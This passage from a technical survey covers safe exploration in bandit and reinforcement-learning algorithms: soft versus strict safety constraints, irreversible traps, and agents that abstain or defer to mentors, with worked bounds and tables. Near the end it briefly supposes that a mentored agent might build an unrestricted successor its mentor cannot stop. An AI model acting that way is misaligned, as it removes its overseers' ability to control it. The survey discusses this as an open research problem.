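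Wider intervals also shrink the pessimistic safe set, which here is the set of prices the company may use. The algorithm has the same two phases as Safe-LUCB. For the safety limits that Zibaie and colleagues study in detail, its regret is of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. Privacy increases the constant factor but leaves this rate unchanged.

Zibaie and colleagues also ask how to divide privacy among customers without exceeding a given regret bound. They find an allocation in which no customer can have more privacy unless another has less. If there is no other noise, each customer's privacy noise is proportional to how loose the safety limit is in that customer's direction. A household on a part of the network where the limit is half as loose therefore adds half as much noise. In simulations with three customers and 30,000 rounds, this allocation had lower regret than the alternatives.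 But it gives the least privacy to people who live where the network is weakest. A company that considers this unfair could protect everyone equally and accept slower learning.

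## What is gained by permitting some violations

A strictly safe agent avoids many actions that would have been safe. We can see how much reward it loses as a result by comparing it with an agent under a soft constraint, which may exceed the threshold τ as long as the total violation grows more slowly than the number of rounds T.

As before, safe rounds do not offset unsafe ones. If τ is 0.5 and a doctor alternates between doses with mean costs of 0.2 and 0.8, the total violation over 10,000 patients is 1,500, although the average cost equals the limit. Gangrade and Saligrama treat regret the same way, counting only the shortfalls in reward. An unsafe action can earn more than the best safe one, and if that surplus counted, the agent could lower its regret by breaking the limit.

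### Doubly optimistic play

OPB combines an optimistic estimate of reward with a pessimistic estimate of cost. Chen and colleagues use optimistic estimates for both, which they call doubly optimistic play. The agent does the following:

1. It plays every arm once.
2. In each later round, it treats an arm as allowed if the optimistic estimate of its cost is at most τ.
3. It plays the allowed arm with the highest optimistic reward.

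An arm therefore stays allowed until the data show that it is unsafe. Suppose an unsafe arm's mean cost is Γ above the threshold τ, and all confidence intervals are correct. After n trials, the arm's optimistic cost is at least τ + Γ − 2√(2 log T / n). The arm stays allowed only while its optimistic cost is at most τ, so n ≤ 8 log T / Γ².

The best safe arm is always allowed, because its optimistic cost is never above its true cost. Any other arm the agent plays must therefore have an optimistic reward of at least r⋆, the best safe arm's mean. If the arm's mean is Δ below r⋆, the ordinary UCB argument limits it to n ≤ 8 log T / Δ² plays. If the arm is also unsafe, the larger of Δ and its safety gap Γ sets the limit. Chen and colleagues count each play's combined regret as the larger of Δ and Γ, so each arm adds at most about 8 log T divided by that larger gap to the total.

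Permitting some violations solves the case in which the strictly safe agent with separate arms failed. In that case, an untried arm has a cost of either 0.3 or 0.9, and the threshold is 0.5. If the cost is 0.3, the agent can use the arm from the start. If it is 0.9, the agent drops the arm after at most 460 plays in 10,000 rounds, or about 115 if the observed average cost stays at 0.9. In a million rounds, the limit rises only to about 690 plays. If the arm's reward per round is 0.1 higher than that of the alternatives, the possible gain is 1,000 over 10,000 rounds and 100,000 over a million.

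Chen and colleagues prove a sharper bound with tighter intervals. For long runs, the number of plays of an unsafe arm a is at most about

log T / max(d(r(a), r⋆), d(c(a), τ)).

d(p, q) = p·log(p/q) + (1 − p)·log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) measures how easily data can distinguish a success rate of p from q. It counts as zero if the arm is on the right side of the comparison. For a cost of 0.9 and a threshold of 0.5, the main term is only 25 plays in 10,000 rounds. When rewards and costs are independent, no algorithm that learns well on every problem can beat the same expression with the maximum of the two divergences replaced by their sum. The bound is therefore at most twice as large as necessary.

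Even when gaps are tiny, the combined regret is at most of order √(KT log T) for K arms and T rounds, and this bound does not depend on a safety margin. With four arms and a million rounds, it is about 2,000 without constants and logarithms, while OPB's bound is 102,000 for an initial margin of 0.01. The comparison somewhat favors the soft constraint, because OPB's regret is measured against the best mixture of arms, which can earn more than the best single safe arm.

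### A simulated drug trial

Chen and colleagues tested their methods on data from a trial of a drug for rheumatoid arthritis:

| Dose | Share of patients helped | Share with an infection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 mg | 0.360 | 0.160 |
| 25 mg | 0.340 | 0.259 |
| 75 mg | 0.469 | 0.184 |
| 150 mg | 0.465 | 0.209 |
| 300 mg | 0.537 | 0.293 |

With an infection limit of 0.21, the 75 mg dose is the best safe one, and the 25 mg and 300 mg doses are unsafe. For 50,000 simulated patients, the main term of the bound on unsafe doses allows about 570 uses of 300 mg and 320 of 25 mg. The agent drops 300 mg because of infections, but it can drop 25 mg sooner because it works poorly. Over 500 runs, the number of unsafe doses given stayed well within the bound.

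If the limit is changed slightly, to 0.20, the 150 mg dose is also unsafe, but only by 0.009. Chen and colleagues expect the agent to need about 100,000 patients before it gives this dose to fewer than a third of them. They argue that counting unsafe plays is misleading here, since the dose exceeds the limit by only nine infections per 1,000 patients. This small excess also means that a trial with a few hundred patients would be far too short for the logarithmic bound to matter.

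The most successful version replaced the confidence intervals with Bayesian estimates. For rewards it used Thompson sampling, which randomly draws one plausible value for each arm and acts as if it were true. This doesn't work for costs, because if the best arm's cost is exactly τ, a random draw will exceed τ a constant fraction of the time, and the agent will keep rejecting the best arm. For costs, the agent therefore has to use a value from the low end of the plausible range.

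### Why linear problems still cost √T

With separate arms, the agent only has to learn which arm to play. If actions vary continuously, it must also find the safety limit, and finding it remains slow even when the agent is allowed to cross it.

Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022) demonstrate this in *Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits* with one unknown number, a. A dose x between 0 and 1 earns a reward of x, and the safety limit requires a·x to be at most 1/4. If a is either 0.4995 or 0.5005, the best dose is slightly above or slightly below 0.5. A dose of 0 is clearly worse and a dose of 1 is clearly unsafe, but if the noise has a standard deviation of 1, even a million rounds are too few to tell the two values of a apart reliably. Over those rounds, an agent that always gives a dose of 0.5 loses about 500 in reward if a is 0.4995 and exceeds the limit by a total of 250 if a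 is 0.5005. Changing the dose can reduce one of these losses only by increasing the other.

Their theorem shows that for every algorithm, there is a problem on which the expected regret or the expected violation is at least of order √T, even though every wrong corner of the set of actions is at least 1/8 worse in reward or cost. An agent that knew the limits could achieve regret of order log² T on such problems.

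Allowing some violations helps separate the regret caused by strict safety from the regret caused by not knowing the safety limit. Under strict safety, regret of order √T/ρ over T rounds is unavoidable in the worst case, where ρ is the largest safety margin of any strategy. A soft constraint can remove the factor 1/ρ, but not √T.

The agent can, however, choose whether the √T appears in its regret or in its violation. The algorithm DOSLB takes the best action that could still be safe. In the dosing example, it gives a dose of 1/4 divided by the lowest plausible value of a, which is at least as large as the best safe dose. It therefore loses almost no reward, and uncertainty about a leads almost entirely to violation instead. In general, its regret is of order d² log² T / Ξ for d features, where Ξ measures how clearly the wrong combinations of limits differ from the right one. Its violation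 is of order d√T, up to logarithmic factors.

Most of these violations are small. If the dose exceeds the limit by about 1/√t in round t, the total excess over a million rounds is about 2,000. A hospital that considers an excess of 0.01 harmless would count only the part above that, which is zero after 10,000 rounds and adds up to about 100, however long the trial continues. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that the violation beyond any fixed tolerance grows only with log² T, even if the agent does not know the tolerance.

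In a simulation with two features and a limit of 0.5, DOSLB had almost no regret on average over 10,000 rounds, though it exceeded the limit by about 0.08 per round. Safe-LTS, a strictly safe algorithm based on Thompson sampling, never exceeded the limit but lost more than 7,000 in reward, over a third of what the best action would have earned. At the end, it was often still choosing actions far below the limit. The researchers tested only one small problem, which they designed themselves, so the exact size of the difference between the two algorithms means little.

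### One method with and without strict safety

The algorithms in that simulation differ in more than their safety rule. Gangrade and Saligrama offer a cleaner comparison with three versions of one method, COLTS (Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling). In each round, the agent shifts its estimate of the reward weights by a random vector and its estimates of all the cost weights by the opposite vector, so a shift that makes an action look more rewarding also makes it look safer. The agent then finds the best action under the shifted estimates. If it shifted the cost estimates independently, each additional limit would increase the chance of ruling out the best action.

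S-COLTS is given a safe action and moves the chosen action towards it until even a pessimistic estimate of the cost is within the limit, much as ROFUL does. E-COLTS skips this step and adds some forced exploration. It needs no known safe action, but its guarantee requires that some action has a positive margin. R-COLTS requires only that a safe action exists. It tries several random shifts per round and uses the one with the highest predicted reward.

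The bounds below omit constants, logarithms and factors that depend on the shape of the action set. The figures are for two features and a million rounds, with a known safe action that has a margin of 0.01 and another action that has a margin of 0.25. Both actions earn 0.5 less than the best safe action.

| Version | Regret bound | Violation bound | Regret in the example | Violation in the example |
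|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-COLTS | (1 + (r⋆ − r₀)/s)·√(d³T) + (r⋆ − r₀)·d²/s² | 0 | 164,000 | 0 |
| E-COLTS | (1 + g/m)·√(d³T) + d³/m⁴ | √(d³T) | 10,500 | 2,800 |
| R-COLTS | √(d³T) | √(d³T) | 2,800 | 2,800 |

For E-COLTS, g is an action's reward gap and m is its margin. The bound holds for whichever action makes the bound smallest, and the agent does not have to identify that action. Gangrade and Saligrama interpret the factor 1 + (r⋆ − r₀)/s as the "price" of always being safe.

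Part of that extra regret comes from a poor starting point rather than from strictness. S-COLTS keeps using the safe action it was given, which has a margin of 0.01. Zuo and Stradi's MA-OPS first searches for a safer baseline without breaking the limit, and its regret then depends on that baseline's larger margin. Where such a search is possible, the fair comparison is between R-COLTS and a strict agent that has already found the safer baseline.

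Gangrade and Saligrama also ran the method on a problem with nine features, nine unknown limits and 50,000 rounds, 100 times per version. Doing nothing was always safe, so they left out forced exploration, which makes E-COLTS the same as R-COLTS with one random shift. This version had a median regret of about 600 and a total violation of roughly 3,300, or 0.07 per round against a limit of 0.27. Extra random shifts reduced the regret considerably and raised the violation slightly. S-COLTS broke no limits in any run, although its failure probability was set at 0.1. It had slightly lower regret than Safe-LTS and took about a fifth of the computing time.

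The violations here are several times larger than the regret. An agent that learns quickly by this measure may still spend a long time noticeably above the limit.

### Finding the best safe arm when trials are harmless

When unsafe trials harm nobody, as in a simulator, the agent can test any action, and only its final choice has to be safe. *Active Learning with Safety Constraints* (Camilleri, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2022) studies how many trials the agent needs to make that choice. Its algorithm, BESIDE, returns an action that, with probability at least 1 − δ, earns at most ε less than the best safe action and exceeds the safety limit by at most ε.

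BESIDE saves trials by using the easier reason to reject an arm. Consider three arms:

- Arm 1 is the best safe arm and has a margin of 0.3.
- Arm 2 earns almost as much as arm 1 but exceeds the limit by 0.4.
- Arm 3 earns 0.4 less than arm 1 and exceeds the limit by only 0.01.

The agent rejects arm 2 for its cost and arm 3 for its reward. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, this takes 1/0.3² + 1/0.4² + 1/0.4², or about 24 trials. An agent that first determined whether each arm was safe would need about 10,000 trials for arm 3 alone. In an experiment with up to 100 arms, BESIDE needed as few as half the trials of a method that checks safety first.

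According to Camilleri and colleagues, finding the best safe arm is, in the worst case, no harder than finding the best arm with no safety limit. Each trial reveals both reward and cost, so the agent can learn about both at once. The large factors by which strict safety slows learning therefore come from the ban on unsafe trials, not from having a second quantity to learn.

Camilleri and colleagues apply the same idea to training a classifier that must keep its false positive rate below a limit. Here, a trial means asking for the correct label of an example, which is harmless. On data about people's incomes, their method needed about half as many labels as random selection to reach the same false positive rate.

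### When costs change over time

All these results assume that each action's mean cost stays the same. If an opponent can change costs at will, even a soft constraint may be too demanding. Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009), in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints*, prove this with two arms and a limit of zero on the average cost:

| Arm | Calm round | Bad round |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | reward 1, cost −1 | reward 1, cost 1 |
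| Cautious | reward 0, cost −1 | reward −1, cost −1 |

The opponent starts with bad rounds until the agent has played the cautious arm at least a quarter of the time, then switches to an equal number of calm rounds. If the agent never reaches a quarter, its average cost stays above 0.5 and it breaks the limit.

Suppose the agent plays the cautious arm in 250 of 1,000 bad rounds, and 1,000 calm rounds follow. In hindsight, it could have played the risky arm throughout, with an average cost of zero and a reward of 2,000. Its actual reward is at most 1,500. The opponent can repeat this pattern in ever longer cycles, and the proof shows that by the end of each cycle the agent has fallen behind by at least 1/8 per round. Regret therefore grows in proportion to T unless the agent breaks the limit.

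The difficulty comes partly from the standard of comparison. *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints* (2024) specifies that the result concerns the best strategy in hindsight that meets the limit on average. Here that strategy breaks the limit in every bad round and makes up for it later. An agent cannot safely copy it without knowing that calm rounds will follow. Mannor and colleagues also find the most that an agent can guarantee, which in this game is 1 − q per round, where q is the share of bad rounds. When q is 1/2, this is half of what the best strategy in hindsight achieves.

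Later work lowered the standard in a different way. Suppose the safest strategy stays below the cost limit by a margin of ρ in every round, and no strategy exceeds the limit by more than 1. Then a mixture that gives the best strategy a weight of ρ/(1 + ρ) and the safest strategy the rest is always safe, so an agent can compete with that fraction of the best reward. For ρ = 0.1, the fraction is only 9%.

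Real costs rarely change this adversarially. In *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs*, Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues (2026) measure the change by C, the distance between the arms' mean costs and a fixed set of costs, summed over all rounds. If only one arm's mean cost differs from its fixed value, by 0.1 in 1,000 rounds, C is 100. The rewards may change in any way.

If the agent sees the costs of all arms after each round, both regret and positive violation over T rounds are of order √T + C, up to logarithms. For a million rounds and C = 100, √T + C is 1,100. The agent does not need to know C.

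If it sees only the cost of the arm it played, it may miss changes in the others. The algorithm therefore begins with about T^β rounds in which it plays all arms equally often, including unsafe ones. The violation is then of order T^β + C, for β of at least 1/2, and the regret of order T^β + C·T^(1−β). In the example:

| β | Rounds of forced exploration | Violation | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 101,000 |
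| 2/3 | 10,000 | 10,100 | 20,000 |

More forced exploration reduces regret but harms more people early on. With β = 1/2, C = 1,000 makes the regret bound as large as T, so the guarantee is useful only for small changes in cost. Stradi and colleagues also limit the expected cost of a mixture of arms, so an algorithm could sometimes play an unsafe arm even with zero violation.

### When the first violation is too many

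Chen and colleagues defend soft constraints by pointing out that many limits are not sharp boundaries. A drop in a patient's liver function slightly beyond the threshold has almost the same effect as one just within it, and engineers build safety factors into their components. Even when the mean meets its limit, many individual patients exceed the threshold, so a mean slightly over the limit changes little as long as extreme reactions are rare.

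These arguments support small violations, but the early violations can be large. A doubly optimistic agent with separate arms tries every arm once, even the dangerous ones. Prior knowledge can limit this damage. The linear version allows known limits alongside the unknown ones, so a hospital could set a firm maximum dose from animal studies and let the agent search below it for the unknown limit.

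Early patients also bear more of the violations, while later patients benefit most from what the agent learned. If the excess shrinks as 1/√t, the first quarter of patients bears half of the total excess. This inequality matters less when the same people are present throughout, as with a company's regular customers.

Which rule is better depends on how bad a violation is compared with lost reward. Suppose one unit of excess cost is as bad as h units of lost reward. Ignoring constants, a strictly safe agent loses about √T/ρ in the worst case, while an agent with regret and violation of order √T loses about (1 + h)·√T. The soft constraint is therefore better when h is below 1/ρ − 1, which is 9 for ρ = 0.1 and 99 for ρ = 0.01. The h for an annoying notification is probably below these thresholds, but the h for a death is above them. An agent that must try every arm once to learn which ones are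 fatal will also cause deaths before its violation rate starts to fall.

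## When a mistake cannot be undone

The UCB rule tries every arm at least once. This is acceptable because rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a bad trial loses at most 1 and later rounds can make up for it. All the regret bounds so far depend on a similar limit, either on each loss or on the average loss.

Suppose instead that one untried arm earns 0.1 more per round than the safe action, while another loses a million each time the agent plays it. Over 10,000 rounds, the good arm can earn at most 1,000 more than the safe action. An agent that plays the bad arm once and the good arm from then on has a regret of about 1,000,000. An agent that plays the bad arm once and then only the safe action has a regret of about 1,001,000. Their regrets differ by only 0.1%, even though only the first agent learned to play the good arm.

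Without a limit on losses, expected regret can be infinite. Suppose an arm loses 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each term adds 1 to the average loss, so the average loss is infinite. An agent that tries this arm once has the same infinite expected regret as one that tries it a thousand times. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, point out that heavy-tailed rewards do not cause this problem as long as every action's mean is bounded.

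A mistake can also be permanent when all rewards lie between 0 and 1, if an action changes which rewards are available later. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with two actions. One earns 1 per round for as long as the agent keeps choosing it. The other leads to a trap, a state in which the agent earns 0 forever. In a second possible world, the two actions are swapped. However the agent chooses its first action, it enters the trap with probability at least 1/2 in at least one of these worlds, so its expected loss there over T rounds is about T/2 or more.

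Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. They object to the common workaround of comparing the agent with the best policy from its current state. By that measure, an agent in the trap incurs no further regret, because no action would help.

Reward saved from earlier rounds cannot make up for an irreversible mistake, so a safety budget built from that reward does not help. The agent has to stay safe by giving up rounds or asking for help instead.

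### Abstaining in unfamiliar situations

Liaw and Plaut study an agent that already has a policy that works well in familiar situations and must decide when to use it. In each round, it sees d numbers describing the situation. It can abstain, which always earns 0, or commit, which means following the policy. Committing earns at most 1 on average but may lose any amount. Abstaining gives no information about what committing would have earned.

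In the model, the origin is the most familiar situation, and distance from it measures how unfamiliar a situation is. The model assumes that committing at the origin has a positive mean reward and that this mean changes by at most L per unit of distance. Committing at a distance of 3 can therefore lose at most 3L on average, and this limit is higher for less familiar situations.

The paper's first impossibility theorem shows that the agent must account for this distance. Suppose a situation lies more than R from the origin with probability 1/R, which makes the average distance infinite. If committing earns 1 − L × distance, any agent that always commits in the first round has infinite expected regret. With small changes, the proof also covers agents that commit with a fixed probability or wait a fixed number of rounds before committing.

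The second theorem shows that caution may not be enough. Suppose every situation in a run of T rounds is at distance T from the origin. In one world, committing always earns 1, and in another it earns 1 − LT. With L = 1 and 10,000 rounds, a single commitment loses 9,999 in the bad world, while never committing misses out on 10,000 in the good one. If both worlds are equally likely, every algorithm has an expected regret of about 5,000 or more, and this minimum grows in proportion to T.

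Between these extremes, the agent can learn with a cautious algorithm:

1. It marks out a trusted region, a ball of radius log T around the origin, and divides it into small cubes with sides of T^(−1/(d+2)).
2. If the current situation lies outside the trusted cubes, it abstains.
3. If the situation lies inside one, the agent works out the highest mean reward that committing could have in that cube, given the rewards it has seen there. If this is negative, it abstains, and does so on every later visit.
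4. Otherwise, it commits and adds the reward to the cube's record.

Inside the trusted region, the agent is as optimistic as in doubly optimistic play and keeps committing until it has evidence of harm. It rules out only trials that could lose more than about L·log T on average. For L = 1, this limit is 9.2 in a run of 10,000 rounds and 13.8 in a run of a million. The region grows with T because a longer run can absorb a larger single loss. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that errors in their model are irreparable only for a fixed T. A limit that grows with T may suit a company, but in a medical trial it would let the agent risk more harm to one patient when more patients come later.

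The regret is at most of order

(L + σ²)·T^((d+1)/(d+2))·(log T)^(d+1) + T·P(distance ≥ log T),

where σ is the scale of the noise. The last term is the reward lost by abstaining outside the trusted region. These abstentions take the place of the safety budget, and their number depends on how often unfamiliar situations arise, not on a safety margin. If the chance of a distance above R is e^(−R/2), the agent abstains there about 1,000 times in a million rounds. If the chance is 1/R, it does so about 72,000 times. For any fixed distribution of situations, this share of the rounds falls to zero as T grows.

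The first term, which covers learning inside the region, is large. With one feature and L + σ² = 1, it stays above T, the most an agent that always abstains could lose, for about the first 24 million rounds. With two features, it stays above T for about 9 × 10¹⁹ rounds. One reason is that the algorithm treats each cube separately. With two features and a million rounds, there are about 600,000 cubes, and the algorithm does not use a trial in one cube to learn about its neighbours, although the assumption about L would allow it.

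The guarantee also requires the situations to be independent draws from one fixed distribution, and the agent must know L and σ. If the true L is ten times larger than assumed, the agent risks ten times as much harm at the edge of the region. Finally, abstaining has to be safe, which it is not for a car in the middle of a motorway.

### Checking an action before using it

An agent could test the action where it does no harm instead of abstaining, as in *Online Learning 2*. The sequel to that post lets the agent switch between testing and real use throughout the run. An opponent may change the rewards and risks in every round.

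As before, an arm's payoff is its reward minus a penalty of C/q, where C is its probability of causing a catastrophe, and one arm carries no risk. The agent picks an arm, then randomly either checks it or uses it. A check reveals the arm's reward and risk but earns nothing. The agent earns the payoff only in real use, which reveals nothing. The ideal probability of a check is C/(z·q), up to a maximum of 1, where z is the largest penalty the agent will accept in a round. If an arm's penalty exceeds z, the agent only ever checks it, so penalties in real use are at most z, however small q is.

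With suitable settings, the regret and the number of checks are both of order √(K log K)·T^(5/6) with high probability, where K is the number of arms and T is the number of rounds. For four arms and a million rounds, z is 10, the agent checks at least one round in ten, and the bound is about 235,000, ignoring constant factors. The post describes this bound as loose and gives a rate closer to T^(2/3) as the goal.

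The bound does not contain 1/q, but it requires the agent to have estimates of the ideal checking probabilities that are never too low and whose total is too high by at most a constant factor. For q = 10⁻²⁰ and z = 10, an arm with C = 10⁻²⁰ needs a check one time in ten, and an arm with C = 10⁻¹⁹ needs one every time. Someone has to supply estimates that reflect such tiny differences in risk.

### Asking a mentor what to do

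A mentor can show the agent a good action without the agent having to try the bad ones. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) defines each round's payoff as the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. The product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run. Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's.

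Avoiding an irreversible mistake is far more demanding than keeping ordinary regret low. Suppose the agent adds a risk of 1/√T in each of T rounds. Over 10,000 rounds, that is 1% per round, and the added risks sum to 100. A total regret of 100 would be excellent for a bandit algorithm, but the agent's chance of surviving every round is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The total added risk, not just the average per round, has to approach zero as runs get longer.

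The agent never observes the risks, since in reality one sees only whether a catastrophe happened. It learns by asking the mentor to demonstrate an action and by assuming "local generalization", which means that if the agent copies what the mentor did in a similar situation, the risk rises by at most L times the distance between the two situations.

Even so, asking rarely is not enough in general. In one example, the situations are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into 10,000 sections. In each section one of two actions is safe, and which one it is does not depend on the other sections. The other action carries a small risk, which averages 1/40,000 for L = 1. If the agent asks 1,000 times in a million rounds, it learns nothing about at least 90% of the sections and guesses wrong in about half of those. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is then about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor is never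 at risk. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of rounds in which the agent asks goes to zero, worst-case regret approaches 1, the highest possible value.

The agent can do better if the mentor follows a rule from a known class that is not too complex, such as "treat if blood pressure is below some value". The algorithm in the 2025 paper works as follows:

1. The agent gives a weight to each rule the mentor might be following and draws a proposed action according to these weights.
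2. It looks for a stored situation close to the current one in which the mentor took the proposed action. If there is none, it asks the mentor, copies the answer and stores it.
3. If there is one, it takes the proposed action.
4. It also asks in a small share of rounds chosen at random, and lowers the weight of every rule that disagrees with the answer.

The random questions limit the number of mistakes, and the distance check limits the risk of each. For example, with 100 million rounds, one feature and L = 1, and ignoring logarithms and the complexity of the rule, the agent asks at random in 1% of rounds, which leaves about 100 mistakes. It acts alone only within a distance of 0.0001 of a stored situation, so each mistake adds a risk of at most 0.0001, and the total added risk is about 0.01.

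Questions to the mentor are the safety budget here. With d features, their number is of order T^((2d+1)/(2d+2)), so the share of rounds with a question is of order T^(−1/(2d+2)). The total added risk has the same order. In a run of 100 million rounds, this gives:

| Features | Share of rounds with a question | Total added risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
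| 100 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

With ten features, it would take 10⁴⁴ rounds to bring either figure down to 1%, because the agent has to ask questions throughout the space of possible situations, which grows very quickly with each feature. With one feature and 100 million rounds, the 2024 version of the algorithm asks about 4.6 million questions instead of a million, but the added risk is only about 0.002.

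In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues extend the result to agents that must also earn reward in environments with traps. The agent and the mentor start from the same state and then follow separate paths, so an agent that enters a trap keeps accumulating regret. A deviation from the mentor's path can lose at most the whole run's reward, about T. If the total probability of a harmful deviation is of order T^(−1/(2d+2)), the expected loss is of order T times this, or T^((2d+1)/(2d+2)). An agent that avoids catastrophe reliably enough therefore also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor.

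### When the advisor is safe but not very good

Kosoy's agent can learn to outperform its advisor. It starts with N hypotheses about how the world works and how the advisor behaves, one of which is true. The sets of states and actions are finite. In any round, the agent can delegate, which means the advisor acts and the agent watches.

The advisor must be "ε-sane", meaning that it never takes an action that destroys long-term value, and in every state it takes an optimal action with probability greater than ε. In a plain bandit problem, where every action is safe, an advisor that picks uniformly at random among the K arms qualifies if ε is below 1/K. An agent that always delegated to this advisor would lose reward at a steady rate.

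The agent draws a hypothesis according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy under that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take the same action under every hypothesis it still considers plausible. If so, the action must be safe, and the agent takes it. Otherwise, it delegates to the advisor. If the advisor then takes the action, the agent can discard the hypotheses under which the advisor would never do so. If the advisor repeatedly fails to take it, the hypothesis the agent was following becomes less plausible. If the advisor would take the action with probability ε = 0.01 under that hypothesis, the chance of about 300 delegations without it is 5%, by the same calculation as in the test for rare catastrophes.

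Future rewards are discounted by a factor γ per round, so roughly D = 1/(1 − γ) rounds matter. Regret over those rounds is of order D^(3/4), and with high probability the number of delegations is of order D^(1/4). When D is 100 million, D^(1/4) is only 100.

A poor advisor mainly makes the agent delegate more often. Both the regret bound and the delegation bound depend on the advisor's quality through 1/ε + K, where K is the number of actions. The regret bound grows with the fourth root of this sum, and the delegation bound grows with its 3/4 power. With five actions, lowering ε from 0.2 to 0.001 makes the sum about 100 times as large, which multiplies the regret bound by 3.2 and the delegation bound by 32.

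The number of hypotheses, N, matters more because both bounds grow at least as fast as N^(3/2). Ignoring constants, with five actions, ε = 0.1 and ten hypotheses, the regret bound is below the largest possible loss only if the horizon exceeds about 35 million rounds. With 100 hypotheses, the horizon must exceed 69 trillion rounds.

### Expecting the worst from anything new

The agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, rather than a short list of hypotheses, and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also considers environments in which rewards fall to −M, where M is large.

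Some of these environments behave just like the real one until an event E first happens, then give a reward of −M forever after. Past data cannot rule them out, because E has not happened yet. The agent has become used to rewards near the top of the range it considers possible, so it has little to gain from trying anything new and a great deal to lose. The method is named after this imbalance.

In each round, the agent proceeds as follows:

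1. It predicts its discounted future reward per round. If this is −1 or less, a mentor chooses the action.
2. With probability t^(−1/3) in round t, it hands control to a randomly chosen mentor for a longer period, so that it can learn from what the mentor does.
3. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest predicted reward.

If the agent assigns probability p to rewards being −M forever, its prediction is at most 1 − (M + 1)·p. It therefore hands over control whenever p is at least 2/(M + 1), which is 0.002 for M = 999. Raising M makes the agent react to smaller risks.

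The safety theorem concerns events that a short program can detect. If the shortest program that detects an event has k bits and M is at least 2^(k + C), where C is a fixed constant, the agent never causes the event before a mentor does. The required M doubles with each additional bit in the program.

Mentor control is the safety budget, and it has two parts. The number of safety handovers does not grow with T. Its expected value is at most

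M·log(1/w)/(1 − γ),

where w is the weight the agent initially gives to the true environment. For γ = 0.99, w = 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and an event that takes 30 bits to describe, this is about 7 trillion rounds, even leaving out C. The periods of learning from mentors take up of order T^(2/3)·log T rounds. For γ = 0.99, the schedule used in the proof still gives mentors control about 70% of the time around round one million, and 26% around round one billion.

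In all but about T^(2/3) of the first T rounds, the agent's expected future reward is at worst slightly below that of its best mentor. This comparison starts from the agent's current situation, so it ignores earlier damage. Plaut and colleagues criticise this kind of measure. Protection against lasting damage has to come from the safety theorem.

### What the guarantees take for granted

For 100 million rounds, leaving out constants and logarithms, the methods use up the following numbers of rounds:

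| Method | Rounds given up | Order | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liaw and Plaut, if the chance of a distance above R is e^(−R/2) | Abstentions outside the trusted region | T^(1/2) | 10,000 |
| Adversarial bandit with catastrophes | Checks | T^(5/6) | 4.6 million |
| Plaut and colleagues (2025), one feature | Questions to the mentor | T^(3/4) | 1 million |
| Kosoy, for a horizon of this length | Delegations | D^(1/4) | 100 |
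| Ebtekar and Cohen | Periods of learning from mentors | T^(2/3) | 215,000, plus safety handovers |

An agent that starts with more information needs less help, so these figures can't be used to rank the methods. Kosoy's agent delegates so rarely because its short initial list of hypotheses includes the true one.

The mentor's own safety limits what the agent can achieve. If the mentor has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe in each round, its chance of avoiding one over 100 million rounds is about e^(−100). An agent that causes a catastrophe immediately therefore has almost no regret relative to the mentor. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application.

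In Kosoy's model, an unsafe advisor can also mislead the agent. If the advisor takes an action that leads to a trap one time in ten and gets lucky, the agent discards the hypotheses under which a safe advisor would never have taken it, and may then repeat the action on its own. *Catastrophe mitigation using DRL*, an essay that builds on the same approach, adds that requiring an advisor to be safe can be unrealistic. If a disaster may strike at any moment until someone prevents it, every delay carries some risk of permanent loss, so an advisor is safe only if it immediately takes the best possible countermeasure.

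A mentor that is safe when acting alone may also be unsafe after taking over from the agent. For example, a driver who gets the wheel one second before a crash cannot prevent it. Ebtekar and Cohen note that mentors inherit the results of others' earlier actions, and that how far they can stay safe in that position remains to be studied. Their agent might also build a successor without the same restrictions, and the mentor may be unable to stop it.

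The assumption about similar situations is hard to avoid. If any departure from the mentor's action were fatal, however similar the situation, the agent would have to avoid every mistake, which Plaut and colleagues prove is impossible even for fairly simple rules. They argue that the assumption is reasonable if the situation is described suitably. A 3 mm spot on an X-ray usually carries about the same cancer risk as a 3.1 mm spot, and if the risk did jump at 3 mm, a good description would represent the two spots as very different.

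But someone has to find that description or build a detector that behaves as if it had one. A wet road and an icy one can look almost the same to a camera. An agent that has seen wet roads and measures distance between images would treat the ice as familiar and not ask for help. According to the 2025 paper, its algorithm needs the equivalent of a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has yet built.

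The true hypothesis also has to be among those the agent considers. Kosoy's agent stops delegating when an action is safe under every remaining hypothesis, but the action may still be unsafe if none of those hypotheses is true. A longer list of hypotheses is more likely to include the true one, but N^(3/2) grows quickly with the length of the list. Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's rule belongs to the known class, and both of their bounds grow in proportion to the complexity of that class.

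Ebtekar and Cohen's agent can consider far more possibilities, since the number of safety handovers grows only with log(1/w). However, no computer can carry out the agent's calculations exactly, so a practical version would have to approximate them, perhaps with a neural network. It could then give no weight to the environment it is actually in.
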